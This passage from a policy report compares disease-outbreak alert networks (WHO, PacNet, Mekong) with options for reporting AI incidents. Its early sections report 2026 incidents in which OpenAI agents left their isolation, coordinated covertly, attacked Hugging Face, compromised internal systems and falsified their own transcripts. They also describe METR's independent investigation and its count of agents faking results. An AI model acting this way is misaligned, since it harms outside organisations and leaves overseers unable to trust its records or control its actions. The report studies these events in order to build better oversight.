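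Anthropic's disclosure, which Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July, shows that one company's admission can prompt another's. The British case came from a government institute that was testing the model in July, and it had the records because it ran the test. The institute could also rerun the scenario to investigate the causes, and it published the results in October.

In health, the first rumour of an outbreak usually comes from someone near the patients. Among these five AI incidents, Hugging Face was the only affected organisation that noticed the problem itself. In the other four, a developer or a tester had the first evidence, so a newspaper could not have found it without help from an insider.

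This limits what the main public monitor can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched an AI incidents monitor in November 2023. Its software searches news from around the world for reports of harm from AI and of hazards that might have led to harm. It groups articles about the same event and sorts them by industry, kind of harm, and other categories. Anyone can search the results.

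The OECD monitor does roughly what WHO's software does in the first stage of screening. It can show that reports of chatbots harming users are rising in several countries at once, a pattern that a single regulator might miss. But the OECD has no procedure for asking a developer whether a story is true, and developers have no duty to reply. Incidents enter the database because journalists wrote about them, so it may retain false stories, and it misses incidents that were kept secret. It is also likely to under-represent languages and countries that get little press coverage.

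METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also carried out the most detailed outside investigation of an AI incident so far.

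### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after acknowledging its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and results.

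| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; exact times for most individual actions |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Models | Free use of an OpenAI model to analyse the data, worth about $400,000 | The main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
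| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the agents, their reasoning and their cooperation | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs |
| Publication | A right to describe the scope and terms | A right to publish other non-public information that OpenAI wanted removed |

The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that roughly 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier public account was that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A country deciding how worried to be would want to know which account was true.

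The repeat visits gave the investigators more evidence. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what this selection might miss, OpenAI invited them back and provided almost 1,200 transcripts found with a simpler and broader search. WHO's second message to China, on 2 January 2020, served the same purpose but achieved much less.

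Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. More than 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though the ones METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could have altered them. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but can't rule it out. Investigators of AI incidents therefore have to consider whether the AI changed the evidence, a problem that health officials testing blood samples mostly don't have.

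The team also had more material than anyone could read in six days, since many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. It gave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the humans sometimes caught late. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

The agreed dates also limited what METR could examine. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR could not examine either matter. It also could not examine whether agents had used the same messages to attack anyone other than Hugging Face, which is what other potentially affected organisations would have most needed to know.

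METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected some of its editing decisions, since a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators again. WHO has long had the same difficulty with governments. As a useful safeguard, METR's report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text discloses. Readers can't check this, but if OpenAI had cut something essential, METR would have had to either make a false statement or publish a damaging one.

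The Decoder reports that METR now argues outside investigators of the worst incidents should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Access to training data matters because OpenAI's own inquiry into the Hugging Face breach found that training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's seven questions did not cover that possibility.

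### The EU AI Office's inquiry

METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, can require answers, and WHO has no comparable powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's two main powers. The office can demand information, with fines for developers that don't reply or that mislead it. If the information is not enough, it can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and request technical access, including to source code.

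These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August.

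The EU AI Office sent requests about the incidents in October, after deciding that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU.

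Both companies replied. In early December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and a spokesperson stressed that it had "only sent requests for information". Formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not said publicly whether anyone in Europe was affected. It may know, but an organisation that wants to check its own systems can't use the answer unless the Commission shares it.

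How far the law reaches is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts have questioned this argument. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act would not apply to the kind of incident that outsiders are least able to detect.

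Staffing is a smaller problem. The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. That is probably enough to question a handful of large companies about a few incidents, but it would not be enough to repeat METR's work for every incident.

### Audits under the White House accord

The United States has chosen voluntary checks. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised technical controls on their models, internal staff to monitor safety, outside audits and a board committee to review compliance. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

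The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

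Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a largely positive step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could be very useful for verification. When a question came from abroad, someone independent would already know where the records were and whether they were complete, which METR's team spent much of its time finding out.

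But auditing a company's controls is different from finding out what happened in a particular event. A company can have a good monitoring policy and still have missed what one of its models did on a particular day. The dated commitments also include no duty to publish the auditor's findings, send them to another government or let the auditor answer outside questions. An affected state would benefit only if the audits led companies to make fewer mistakes.

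### Who could send a request to a developer

Suppose a hospital group in Kenya finds that an unknown AI agent has spent two days in its booking system. The health ministry wants to ask the leading developers whether the agent was theirs.

Kenya could write to the companies, as any government can, but it could not oblige them to reply, and its market is too small for a threat to exclude them to matter much. Australia was in a stronger position and got its fullest answers from OpenAI by holding a public parliamentary inquiry. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, Axios reports, and other states have asked it for information. These officials can compel an answer, but they act for their own residents, just as the EU's AI Office acts for the EU.

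A common hub could ask the developer on Kenya's behalf, as WHO does for countries that hear a rumour about a neighbour. It would filter requests first, so that developers received a few well-founded ones. It could disclose the hospital's name only to the developer's investigators. If a developer refused to cooperate over a serious event, the hub could tell other governments what it knew. Developers might agree to this voluntarily at first, much as they have agreed to audits. The hub could also easily copy PAHO's monthly report, listing how many requests each company had received and how quickly it had answered.

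### What evidence would answer it

The ministry would need to say which systems the agent had reached, when, and what it had done there, so that the developer could look for a match. The table lists reasonable questions to ask, with the records that could answer each one.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Was it your model? | Records of the model's outside connections, compared with the hospital's own logs |
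| What did it reach or change? | The full transcript of the agent's actions |
| Has it stopped? | The end of the agent's activity in both sets of records |
| Did it affect anyone else? | A search for similar activity by other agents, before and after the reported dates |
| Have you kept the records? | A copy stored where no agent can alter it |

Only the last question can always be answered within 24 hours, and it should come first. A developer that has promised to preserve its records can take longer to answer the others. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face announced it, even with a public account to work from.

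Comparing two sets of records gives much stronger evidence than trusting either one. Hugging Face reported that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read at OpenAI matched its account. This only works if both sides have kept their records and an agent's activity can be traced to an operator. GovAI's proposed rules on record-keeping and tracing would help. Tracing would be hardest for models that anyone can download. For those, whoever is checking would have to ask the company that rented out the computers.

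When a developer says it found nothing, the hub should treat that answer with particular care, because a developer may search honestly and still miss something, as OpenAI did when it first told Australia that it had no evidence of access to credentials. Tanzania's first negative results in 2025 were not final either. For a serious event, the hub could ask the company's auditor or another outside team to search again. METR's six days of work show that this is feasible, but the computing cost $400,000, so second searches should probably be kept for cases where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

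### Whether the home state would allow it

American developers have so far answered European questions without any public sign that their government tried to stop them. According to The Next Web, EU law applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. But President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July, according to the same report. Fining an AI developer might provoke a similar response, which smaller countries would have more reason to fear.

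The US government is also secretive about its own checks. In August it told companies that it would not publish the framework it uses to vet advanced models before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. It would probably resist any request that would expose those tests or how its intelligence agencies use a model.

Answering a question about one event discloses much less than giving access to a model. Kenya's ministry wants to know whether a particular agent entered a particular system, and the answer needn't reveal how the model works or what else it can do. The US government has less reason to block this request than it had to oppose wider access to Mythos, and it might even prefer a quick private answer to a public hearing. A government would find the request far harder to accept if the agent had been working for its own military, or if an American agency were questioning a Chinese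 developer.

The home state might instead offer to question the developer and pass on the result. This would respect the home state's authority and follow the IHR more closely, since WHO also puts its questions to governments. But the affected state would have to trust a government that could see the evidence and had an interest in the answer. WHO was in the same situation in Dar es Salaam in 2019. The arrangement should therefore let an outside investigator see the records when the two states disagree.

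## Open and restricted alert lists: the Pacific network

Verifying a suspected outbreak can take weeks, and neighbouring countries may need to prepare before then. But publishing every suspected outbreak also does harm, because many prove false and tourists cancel their trips anyway. The Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network tried to solve this with two email lists, a large one for health professionals and a small one for unconfirmed reports.

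The network serves some of the world's smallest health services. About 11.4 million people live in the region, 8.2 million of them in Papua New Guinea and the rest on thousands of other islands and atolls, according to *Acute flaccid paralysis incidence and Zika virus surveillance, Pacific Islands*. A small country's outbreak response team may have two or three members.

### PacNet and PacNet-Restricted

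PacNet, the large list, began in April 1997 with 70 subscribers. By its 25th anniversary it had more than 1,200, according to the Pacific Community, which runs it. Health professionals join by writing to the Pacific Community and post by emailing the list. In 2019, 85% of subscribers were in the islands and 67% worked for island health ministries, according to the minutes of a coordinating meeting (PPHSN, 2019).

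PPHSN's *PacNet* requires a country with an outbreak to post very quickly, even if it lacks some of the details. The suggested format has three parts: a description of the outbreak (suspected cause, number of cases, place, dates and who is falling ill), what the country has done, and what help it needs, such as laboratory testing or bed nets. The last part gives a small country a reason to post. Alicia Hipa of Niue's health ministry recalled that the country received "a lot of advice, help and resources" after it reported dengue in 2012.

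Governments still control what is posted. Paula Vivili, then the Pacific Community's director of public health, told the 2019 meeting that secretariat staff sometimes learn of an outbreak from the media but cannot post it because the country refuses permission. *Review of the Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network, 2023* (Sheel, Tinessia and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar complaint that some countries hold back test results until their own authorities clear them. A voluntary network doesn't avoid this problem, which national focal points also have under the IHR.

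The network set up PacNet-Restricted in 2000 so that unverified reports could reach health ministries and some key allied members as early as possible, according to PPHSN's *Milestones*. When the secretariat can verify a report and the country agrees, it can go to PacNet and onto a public map of alerts. *Milestones* gives no deadline for confirming a restricted report and no procedure for withdrawing a false one. Health ministers credited PacNet and PacNet-Restricted together with a crucial role during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

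The restricted list may also have fallen out of use, since a list kept for rare emergencies is easy to forget. At the 2019 meeting, secretariat staff discussed "setting up a more restricted list" for urgent threats, as if the network didn't already have one. The current instructions for subscribers describe PacNet and a separate list for laboratories, but not PacNet-Restricted.

### WHO's two tiers

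WHO also separates what governments see from what the public sees.

| Channel | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| PacNet-Restricted | Pacific health ministries and some allied members | Unverified outbreak reports |
| PacNet | Health professionals who subscribe | Alerts, situation reports, requests for advice |
| Event Information Site | National focal points | Events that may matter internationally |
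| *Disease Outbreak News* | Anyone | A smaller selection of events |

Article 11 of the IHR governs what WHO may pass on. WHO must send other governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. It may share a state's official report more generally without that state's agreement only if one of these conditions holds:

- WHO's head has declared a public health emergency of international concern.
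- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- Control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the means to carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures.

WHO must also consult the state before releasing the information. It may then inform the public as well, but only if news of the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

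PacNet has no such legal conditions, and it carries far more of the region's ordinary outbreaks. For *Arboviral Disease Outbreaks in the Pacific Islands Countries and Areas*, Matthews, Kaluthotage and colleagues (2022) searched for every reported outbreak of dengue, chikungunya and Zika in the islands between October 2014 and June 2020, and found 104. PacNet had carried 97 of them, ProMED 42 and *Disease Outbreak News* one. Dengue outbreaks usually appeared on PacNet within days of detection.

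The comparison is a little unfair to WHO, because WHO doesn't intend its public notices to cover every dengue outbreak and the researchers could not search the site it runs for focal points. The comparison also can't measure how many outbreaks went unreported. There were probably some, because six PacNet posts described travellers who arrived in Australia or New Zealand with Zika from islands that had not recently reported local spread. Readers on those islands could learn from the posts that Zika might be spreading there.

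Faster reporting made the figures somewhat less accurate. In 2016 PacNet reported 809 confirmed dengue cases in American Samoa, while a study published two years later counted 3,240 suspected cases. A neighbouring government could have used either number to decide whether to spray for mosquitoes.

The Pacific network also lets territories post for themselves. Guam, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands belong to the United States, whose focal point represents them under the IHR. In the network, each is a core member on the same terms as Fiji or Samoa. Posting directly has become more useful since the United States announced its exit from WHO.

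### Counting symptoms instead of diseases

Countries can post only the outbreaks they have detected, and for years many islands detected them late. *Pacific-wide simplified syndromic surveillance for early warning of outbreaks* (2012) explains why earlier warning systems failed. Most followed designs from large countries, and the amount of data overwhelmed small public health teams. Many diseases also needed confirmation from a laboratory overseas.

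In March 2010, officials from across the region met in Auckland to agree on a simpler system, as recorded in WHO's *Meeting for Pacific IHR National Focal Points and PPHSN-EpiNet Representatives* (2010). The result was the Pacific Syndromic Surveillance System. Clinics count a short list of symptoms and send their totals each week to the health ministry, which passes them to WHO's office in Suva, Fiji.

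Reporting doesn't require special software. In Vanuatu, 11 clinics and hospitals sent their totals by email, phone or text message, and staff typed them into a spreadsheet, according to *Challenges to implementation and strengthening of initial COVID-19 surveillance in Vanuatu*. More than 426 cases of influenza-like illness in a week triggered an alert.

*Preparedness for Threat of Chikungunya in the Pacific* reports that the system started in October 2010 and that 20 of the 22 countries and territories had adopted it within a year. By 2023 it was collecting data from more than 200 health facilities (PPHSN, 2023).

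### What the weekly counts miss

In 2017 the Solomon Islands health ministry asked for an evaluation of its part of the system. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting* (Craig, Joshua and colleagues, 2018) used simulated outbreaks because the team had no list of real ones to check against. They took five years of real weekly counts, trimmed the unusual peaks, added the simulated outbreaks in different sizes and recorded how often the alarm went off.

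| Increase in patients | Median share of outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.8% |
| 100% | 21.3% |
| 150% | 27.5% |
| 200% | 40.5% |

The system missed more than half of the invented outbreaks that tripled the number of patients. It did better where the usual count was high and steady, detecting 62% of the largest diarrhoea outbreaks. The false alert rate, or how often the alarm sounded with no invented outbreak to detect, was about 11%. Craig and colleagues call the method "moderately sensitive", which seems too favourable, but they also conclude that no country should rely on it alone.

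Small case numbers and limited coverage were bigger problems than poor compliance. Small numbers make a real rise hard to tell from chance. The ten reporting sites served areas with 45% of the population, and most of the gaps were in the countryside, where most people live. The ministry received 95% of the weekly reports due, and 93% of those arrived on time. In the capital, Honiara, a coordinator collected the figures in person, and some nurses said these visits were the main reason they took part.

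Reporting is much less complete across the region. Sheel and colleagues examined WHO's data from August 2018 to August 2023 and found that Guam had sent two weekly reports, while Nauru and Papua New Guinea had sent none. If that is right, the system had no counts for nearly three quarters of the region's people. The data were incomplete, though, and Sheel and colleagues advise caution.

They also surveyed people who used the system. Of 60 who answered a question about punctuality, 42 said that weekly reports did not always arrive on time. The most common explanations were no internet coverage, no phone credit, and no phone or computer. Yet 59 of 63 said the system gave effective early warnings. The simulation and survey results can both be correct, because managers in Solomon Islands found the counts most valuable during large outbreaks they already knew about, when they needed to see where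 cases were rising.

Improvement has been slow. In August 2024, a WHO epidemiologist pointed out that the guidelines had not changed since 2010, according to the Pacific Community's *26th Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network (PPHSN) Coordinating Body (CB) Meeting* (2025). In 2019, members had endorsed a broader system that would draw on laboratories and other sources as well as symptoms, but they were still discussing it.

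### A dengue alert from clinic to region

Suppose dengue starts to spread in a provincial town in Solomon Islands. On Monday several people with fever visit a clinic, and a nurse writes a few words about each in the logbook. At the end of the week she counts the patients in the logbook who fit each set of symptoms and sends the totals to the ministry. The ministry normally issues its national report within 48 hours, so the report comes out around the middle of the second week.

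If the number of fever patients has risen by only half, the alarm probably won't go off, and the ministry will hear about the outbreak only if the nurse phones. If the alarm goes off, officials call the clinic and send blood samples to a laboratory abroad. The result can take up to three weeks. Craig and colleagues found that officials often hesitate to commit scarce money and staff before the result arrives.

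The ministry now has to decide whether to post on PacNet straight away or wait for the laboratory result, which is the situation the rule about posting incomplete information is meant for. Posting straight away would tell neighbours of suspected dengue in the second week. If the ministry waits, they may not hear until the fifth, and travellers will have carried the virus to other islands in the meantime.

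Once the message has been sent, other countries can act on it without further instructions. New Caledonia's health department would probably advise travellers and alert doctors, as it did after a malaria alert from Vanuatu in July 2022. Others could check their mosquito control and test travellers with fever. Solomon Islands could use the same message to ask for insecticide or an epidemiologist. The Solomon Islands response team, one of 21 national teams in the network, would investigate in the town.

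### Laboratories and money from abroad

Waiting times for laboratory confirmation vary widely. Sheel and colleagues asked laboratory staff how long reference laboratories usually took. The most common answer was three to four weeks in Polynesia, one to two weeks in Micronesia, and less than a week in Melanesia. Only 30 people answered, so the regional differences are uncertain, but a month's wait is too long for an early warning.

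The network also depends on foreign donors, who mostly fund fixed-term projects. In April 2025 the secretariat expected American and EU funds to end that year, while France had promised €4.5 million over four years and Australia would also contribute, according to the Pacific Community's *27th Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network (PPHSN) Coordinating Body (CB) Meeting* (2025). An email list costs little to run, but the laboratories and trained staff needed to produce reliable information for it are expensive.

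A small country investigating an AI incident would depend on outsiders even more than one investigating a disease outbreak. Its regulator might see that software in several clinics was giving dangerous advice, but only the developer could examine the model and its records. The regulator should therefore be able to warn others before the developer replies, just as a health ministry can post a report of suspected dengue before the laboratory returns its results.

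### Counting signs of trouble with AI

Regulators could also borrow the weekly count. A health ministry might ask a few hospitals how many times staff rejected a computer's advice as dangerous, and a consumer agency might count complaints about automated decisions. Neither would have to prove that AI caused the problems.

In a single small country, such counts would probably perform as badly as the Solomon Islands system does with small outbreaks. Three odd prescriptions in a week could easily be chance. But many countries use the same few AI models, so three in each of 20 countries would be a strong signal if somebody added them up. Sheel and colleagues report the same gap in the Pacific, where no system automatically combined and analysed the region's figures, and some outbreaks went unnoticed as a result.

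Pooling reports works only if everyone counts the same thing. Pacific clinics apply even simple definitions inconsistently, and the inconsistency is worse when categories are similar, such as dengue-like and Zika-like illness. An AI incident reporting scheme should start with two or three signs that a nurse or a clerk can recognize without training.

### A first report for a small regulator

The OECD, which runs the news-based AI incidents monitor, has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, most of them optional. The criteria cover the incident and its harms, the people affected, the economic setting, and technical details such as the model and its data. The framework should help researchers compare incidents across countries, and a government with an AI safety institute could eventually fill in much of it.

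A report that asks which model a product uses and what data went into it is too long for an alarm. A regulator with three staff may not know the model, let alone the data, and could spend a week finding out. The early Pacific systems failed because they asked small teams for this kind of detail. A first report could instead follow PacNet's format and fit in an email. The example here is invented.

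| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Dosing assistant used in four clinics; underlying model unknown |
| What happened | It recommended adult doses for children |
| Dates | First noticed on 3 March; may have begun earlier |
| People affected | Two children ill; about 30 prescriptions to check |
| Certainty | Unconfirmed; nurses at two clinics noticed it separately |
| Action taken | Clinics have stopped using the assistant |
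| Help needed | A contact at the developer; someone who can read the system's records |
| Contact and permitted readers | Duty officer's phone number; regulators only |

A common hub could fill in the OECD's criteria later, with the developer's help. It should also phone small regulators regularly instead of waiting for forms, since visits greatly improved reporting in Honiara. The line stating what help is needed matters as much here as it does on PacNet, because a regulator that gets nothing back for its reports will soon stop sending them.

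### HealthAI's network of regulators

Medical AI may get a warning network before other kinds of AI. HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, is building a Global Regulatory Network where national health regulators can share early warnings about unsafe AI tools and information on how the tools perform in practice. Britain's medicines and devices regulator was the first to join, in June 2025, and India followed later that year.

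This design has some advantages over a general list. Medical regulators already collect reports of faulty devices, have legal power over what hospitals may use, and have experience handling unconfirmed complaints about named products. A regulator in a small country could act on a British warning about a scanner without repeating the investigation.

However, the 2025 announcements only promised that members would share warnings. They don't show that the system was operating, and membership alone is weak evidence that it will operate. PacNet's value became clear only from its archive, where anyone with access could check which outbreaks it had reported and how soon. HealthAI could allow a similar check by publishing how many warnings members send each year, how quickly they send them, and how many lead another regulator to act.

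### Naming a company before the facts are in

An unconfirmed report of dengue can hurt a country's tourism, while one about an AI product can hurt a particular company, which may have lawyers and a share price to protect. The report may also name the wrong company. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, it could not tell whose they were, and a guess might have blamed one of OpenAI's competitors.

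Such a report won't stay secret for long on a list with more than 1,000 readers. A restricted list would be safer, though senders should still assume that their messages will leak. They could describe the harm first and name a company only when something concrete links it to the incident, such as the product's label or a matching record. They could also clearly mark each message as unconfirmed.

The developer should receive the message at the same time as the regulators, with the right to reply to everyone on the list but not to block the message. Pacific governments can block reports about their own outbreaks, which is one reason warnings arrive late. The affected state could reasonably keep control over details such as a hospital's name, because it takes the risk of reporting.

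A restricted report also needs a deadline for follow-up. Within two weeks, say, the sender would have to confirm, correct or withdraw it, or explain why the question was still open, and everyone who had received the original would get the update. Otherwise, a false accusation could stay in regulators' files for years, and the company would have no way to clear its name. Confirmed reports that users needed to act on could go to a wider list of hospitals, banks and other organisations.

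### Who decides on membership

The Pacific network lets its members decide who joins. Organisations that want to become allied members of its coordinating body fill in a form explaining what support they can offer, including funding and expertise. In April 2025 the body voted on two Australian applicants. A University of Sydney research group received eight votes, and a national trauma response centre received seven. Island governments hold seven of the body's 13 seats, so they can outvote the allied members if they vote together.

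An AI list could copy the vote and the majority for affected states, but asking applicants what money they can bring would be risky. Developers would be the richest applicants, and one that helped pay for the list might expect to read unconfirmed reports about its rivals. Developers should receive only messages about their own products, plus any warning they need in order to check those products for a fault found elsewhere.

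Home states are a harder case, but I would include them and give them no say over what others post. The American government could order a developer to preserve its records, which a small regulator could not, but it might also press that regulator to drop the complaint. It would probably hear about the report from the company anyway, so leaving it off the list would lose its help without keeping much from it.

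Someone also has to keep the list of members current. Seven of the 60 people who answered the 2023 survey's questions about PacNet said they did not receive its alerts. Six of the seven were public health officers, environmental specialists or inspectors in Micronesian health departments, the kind of staff the alerts were meant for. In April 2025 the chair was still asking for a revision of the mailing list.

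## Sharing without a legal duty: Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian governments have more reason to distrust each other than Pacific island governments do. Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border in 2025. ASEAN's 11 members also make decisions by consensus and hold firmly to the principle of non-interference in each other's internal affairs. The IHR require each member to notify WHO of serious outbreaks but only encourage neighbours to tell each other directly, as Liverani, Teng and colleagues (2018) explain in *Sharing public health data and information across borders*. Health officials in the region exchange warnings anyway, often with people they know personally.

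### ASEAN's own arrangements

ASEAN requires little of governments that would prefer not to share information. Its framework for coordinating health emergencies (ASEAN, 2024) relies on members' "willingness to work collaboratively" and lists the IHR among the rules that apply. A network links the emergency operations centres from which health ministries run their outbreak responses.

The ASEAN BioDiaspora Virtual Centre, hosted by Indonesia's health ministry, assesses the risk from outbreaks that might reach the region. A centre like this can work from published case counts and travel data, so no member has to share its own records. That fits with non-interference, but a centre that relies on public data can't detect an outbreak that nobody has reported publicly. The centre's future is also unsettled. At a three-day workshop in February 2025, its staff and partners reviewed its remit and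 how to secure members' support, according to The Global Health Network's *Strengthening public health surveillance across Southeast Asia*.

In November 2020, ASEAN announced a more ambitious body, the ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases, which it was still setting up in May 2026. Three countries host the centre. Vietnam handles prevention and preparedness, Indonesia (which once refused to share influenza samples with WHO) handles detection and risk assessment, and Thailand handles response and public communication. The Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund's notice *ASEAN Opens Secretariat for Medical Emergencies in Thailand* (2022) gave November 2022 as the launch date. But *ASEAN’s response to mpox* reported that members had not signed the founding agreement by December 2024. In May 2026, their leaders were still welcoming the centre's "planned establishment", according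 to Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN pushes stronger regional healthcare, AI-driven health systems amid pandemic threats* (2026).

Later that month, staff from all three countries met in Phuket and decided not to wait for the signatures. *First time in ASEAN! OICDDC Unites All ACPHEED Pillars* (2026), from Thailand's Department of Disease Control, reports that they discussed gaps in daily coordination, the lack of a shared data platform, and the lack of a clear rule on which events should activate the centre. Their three-year plan provides for quarterly meetings, a common platform, clearer activation rules and model agreements for sending specimens abroad. In *Regional health security architecture in ASEAN countries*, Miyano, Nozaki and colleagues (2026) attribute the centre's difficulties to its division among three hosts and to ASEAN, which can't pass laws and has little control over money.

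### Paired sites along the Mekong

The Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network started earlier and at a much lower level of government. Six health ministers signed memoranda in 2001 and 2007 that gave each country a national coordinator, usually an epidemiologist in the health ministry, and gave the busiest border crossings their own coordinators. Each of the network's sites is a pair of local health offices on opposite sides of a border. The offices in Mukdahan, Thailand, and Savannakhet, Laos, for example, have worked together since 2003. Customs, immigration and border officials also take part.

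The network had four such sites in 2007 and 24 in 2010, according to *The Evolution and Expansion of Regional Disease Surveillance Networks*. Moore and Dausey (2015), in *Local cross-border disease surveillance and control*, counted 25 designated sites by 2012, of which 14 were fully operational.

Paired offices send each other figures on a fixed schedule, which Phommasack and colleagues set out:

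| How often | What they report |
|---|---|
| Daily | Any case of H1N1 influenza, possible polio, SARS, cholera or severe diarrhoea, encephalitis, tetanus, meningitis or diphtheria; any public health emergency of international concern |
| Weekly | Leptospirosis, chikungunya, dengue, typhoid, measles |
| Monthly | Malaria, pneumonia |
| Less often | HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis |

They use a standard form that covers the number of cases and deaths, the place and the presumed cause. Suppose a clinic in Savannakhet sees a suspected case of cholera. The provincial office emails Mukdahan within a day, while the Lao government separately considers whether to notify WHO's regional office in Manila. Mukdahan can start looking for cases without waiting for the news to go from Manila to WHO's New Delhi office, then to Bangkok and back to the border.

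The countries also rehearse together. Between August and October 2006, each ran a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their response to an invented pandemic. The participants came from agriculture, foreign affairs, defence and finance as well as health. In March 2007, 85 people met in Cambodia for a regional exercise that concentrated on what countries would have to do jointly, such as sharing information. Myanmar then used the method in 2008 to plan its response to a severe diarrhoea outbreak, and Laos used it to prepare for the Southeast Asian Games in 2009.

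Joint investigations are more delicate, because one country can't simply investigate in another. *'Science is only half of it'* (Durrance-Bagale, Marzouk and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 experts in regional disease control. One of them, an official from the region, said that governments usually offer joint investigations only in border areas. Lao and Thai teams investigated dengue together in 2005 and 2006, and Lao and Vietnamese teams investigated typhoid and malaria in 2006.

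### The avian influenza case of February 2007

The best-documented investigation is of the first human case in Laos. The patient entered hospital in Vientiane on 15 February and moved to Nong Khai, in Thailand, on the 17th. The Lao response team told the Nong Khai health office about the transfer on the 19th, joint work began on the 20th, and the laboratory result came on the 21st. National officials joined the investigation on 24 and 25 February, and Laos announced the case on the 27th.

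Local teams therefore confirmed the diagnosis two days after first contact, before the national ministries joined them on the ground. No formal agreement covered the investigation, and the revised IHR did not take effect until June. A Thai participant quoted in *Southeast Asia Strategic Multilateral Dialogue on Biosecurity*, which dates the case to 2005, said responders had relied on personal relationships from the network because the two countries belong to different WHO regions.

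This is good evidence that people who know each other can work quickly, but weaker evidence that they will volunteer bad news. The patient had already been in a Thai hospital for two days when the Lao team made contact, so Thailand would probably have found out anyway, and both countries had previously confirmed the virus in poultry. Cholera would be a harder test because governments fear its effect on tourism. Phommasack and colleagues list a joint Lao and Thai investigation of cholera in 2007 but don't say how either side learned of the outbreak.

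### What the evaluations measured

An independent team led by SEAMEO-Tropmed, a Southeast Asian network for tropical medicine, reviewed the Mekong network in 2010 and found that it met its members' needs and had built trust among them.

Moore and Dausey surveyed local managers in 2012. Fifteen replied, from 12 of the 20 sites where at least one side was operating. All kept contact details for their counterparts, 93% shared surveillance information as required, and 79% had taken part in a joint investigation. But only 57% had met staff from another site in the previous six months. On a scale of one to four, the managers rated their reporting to partners at 3.4 and their joint investigations at 2.9. Only 36% had timely access to laboratory tests for all the priority diseases.

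These are officials' ratings of their own work, and the sites that replied were probably among the better ones. Managers rated their reporting to each other at 3.7 where both sides of a border answered, and at 3.1 where only one side did.

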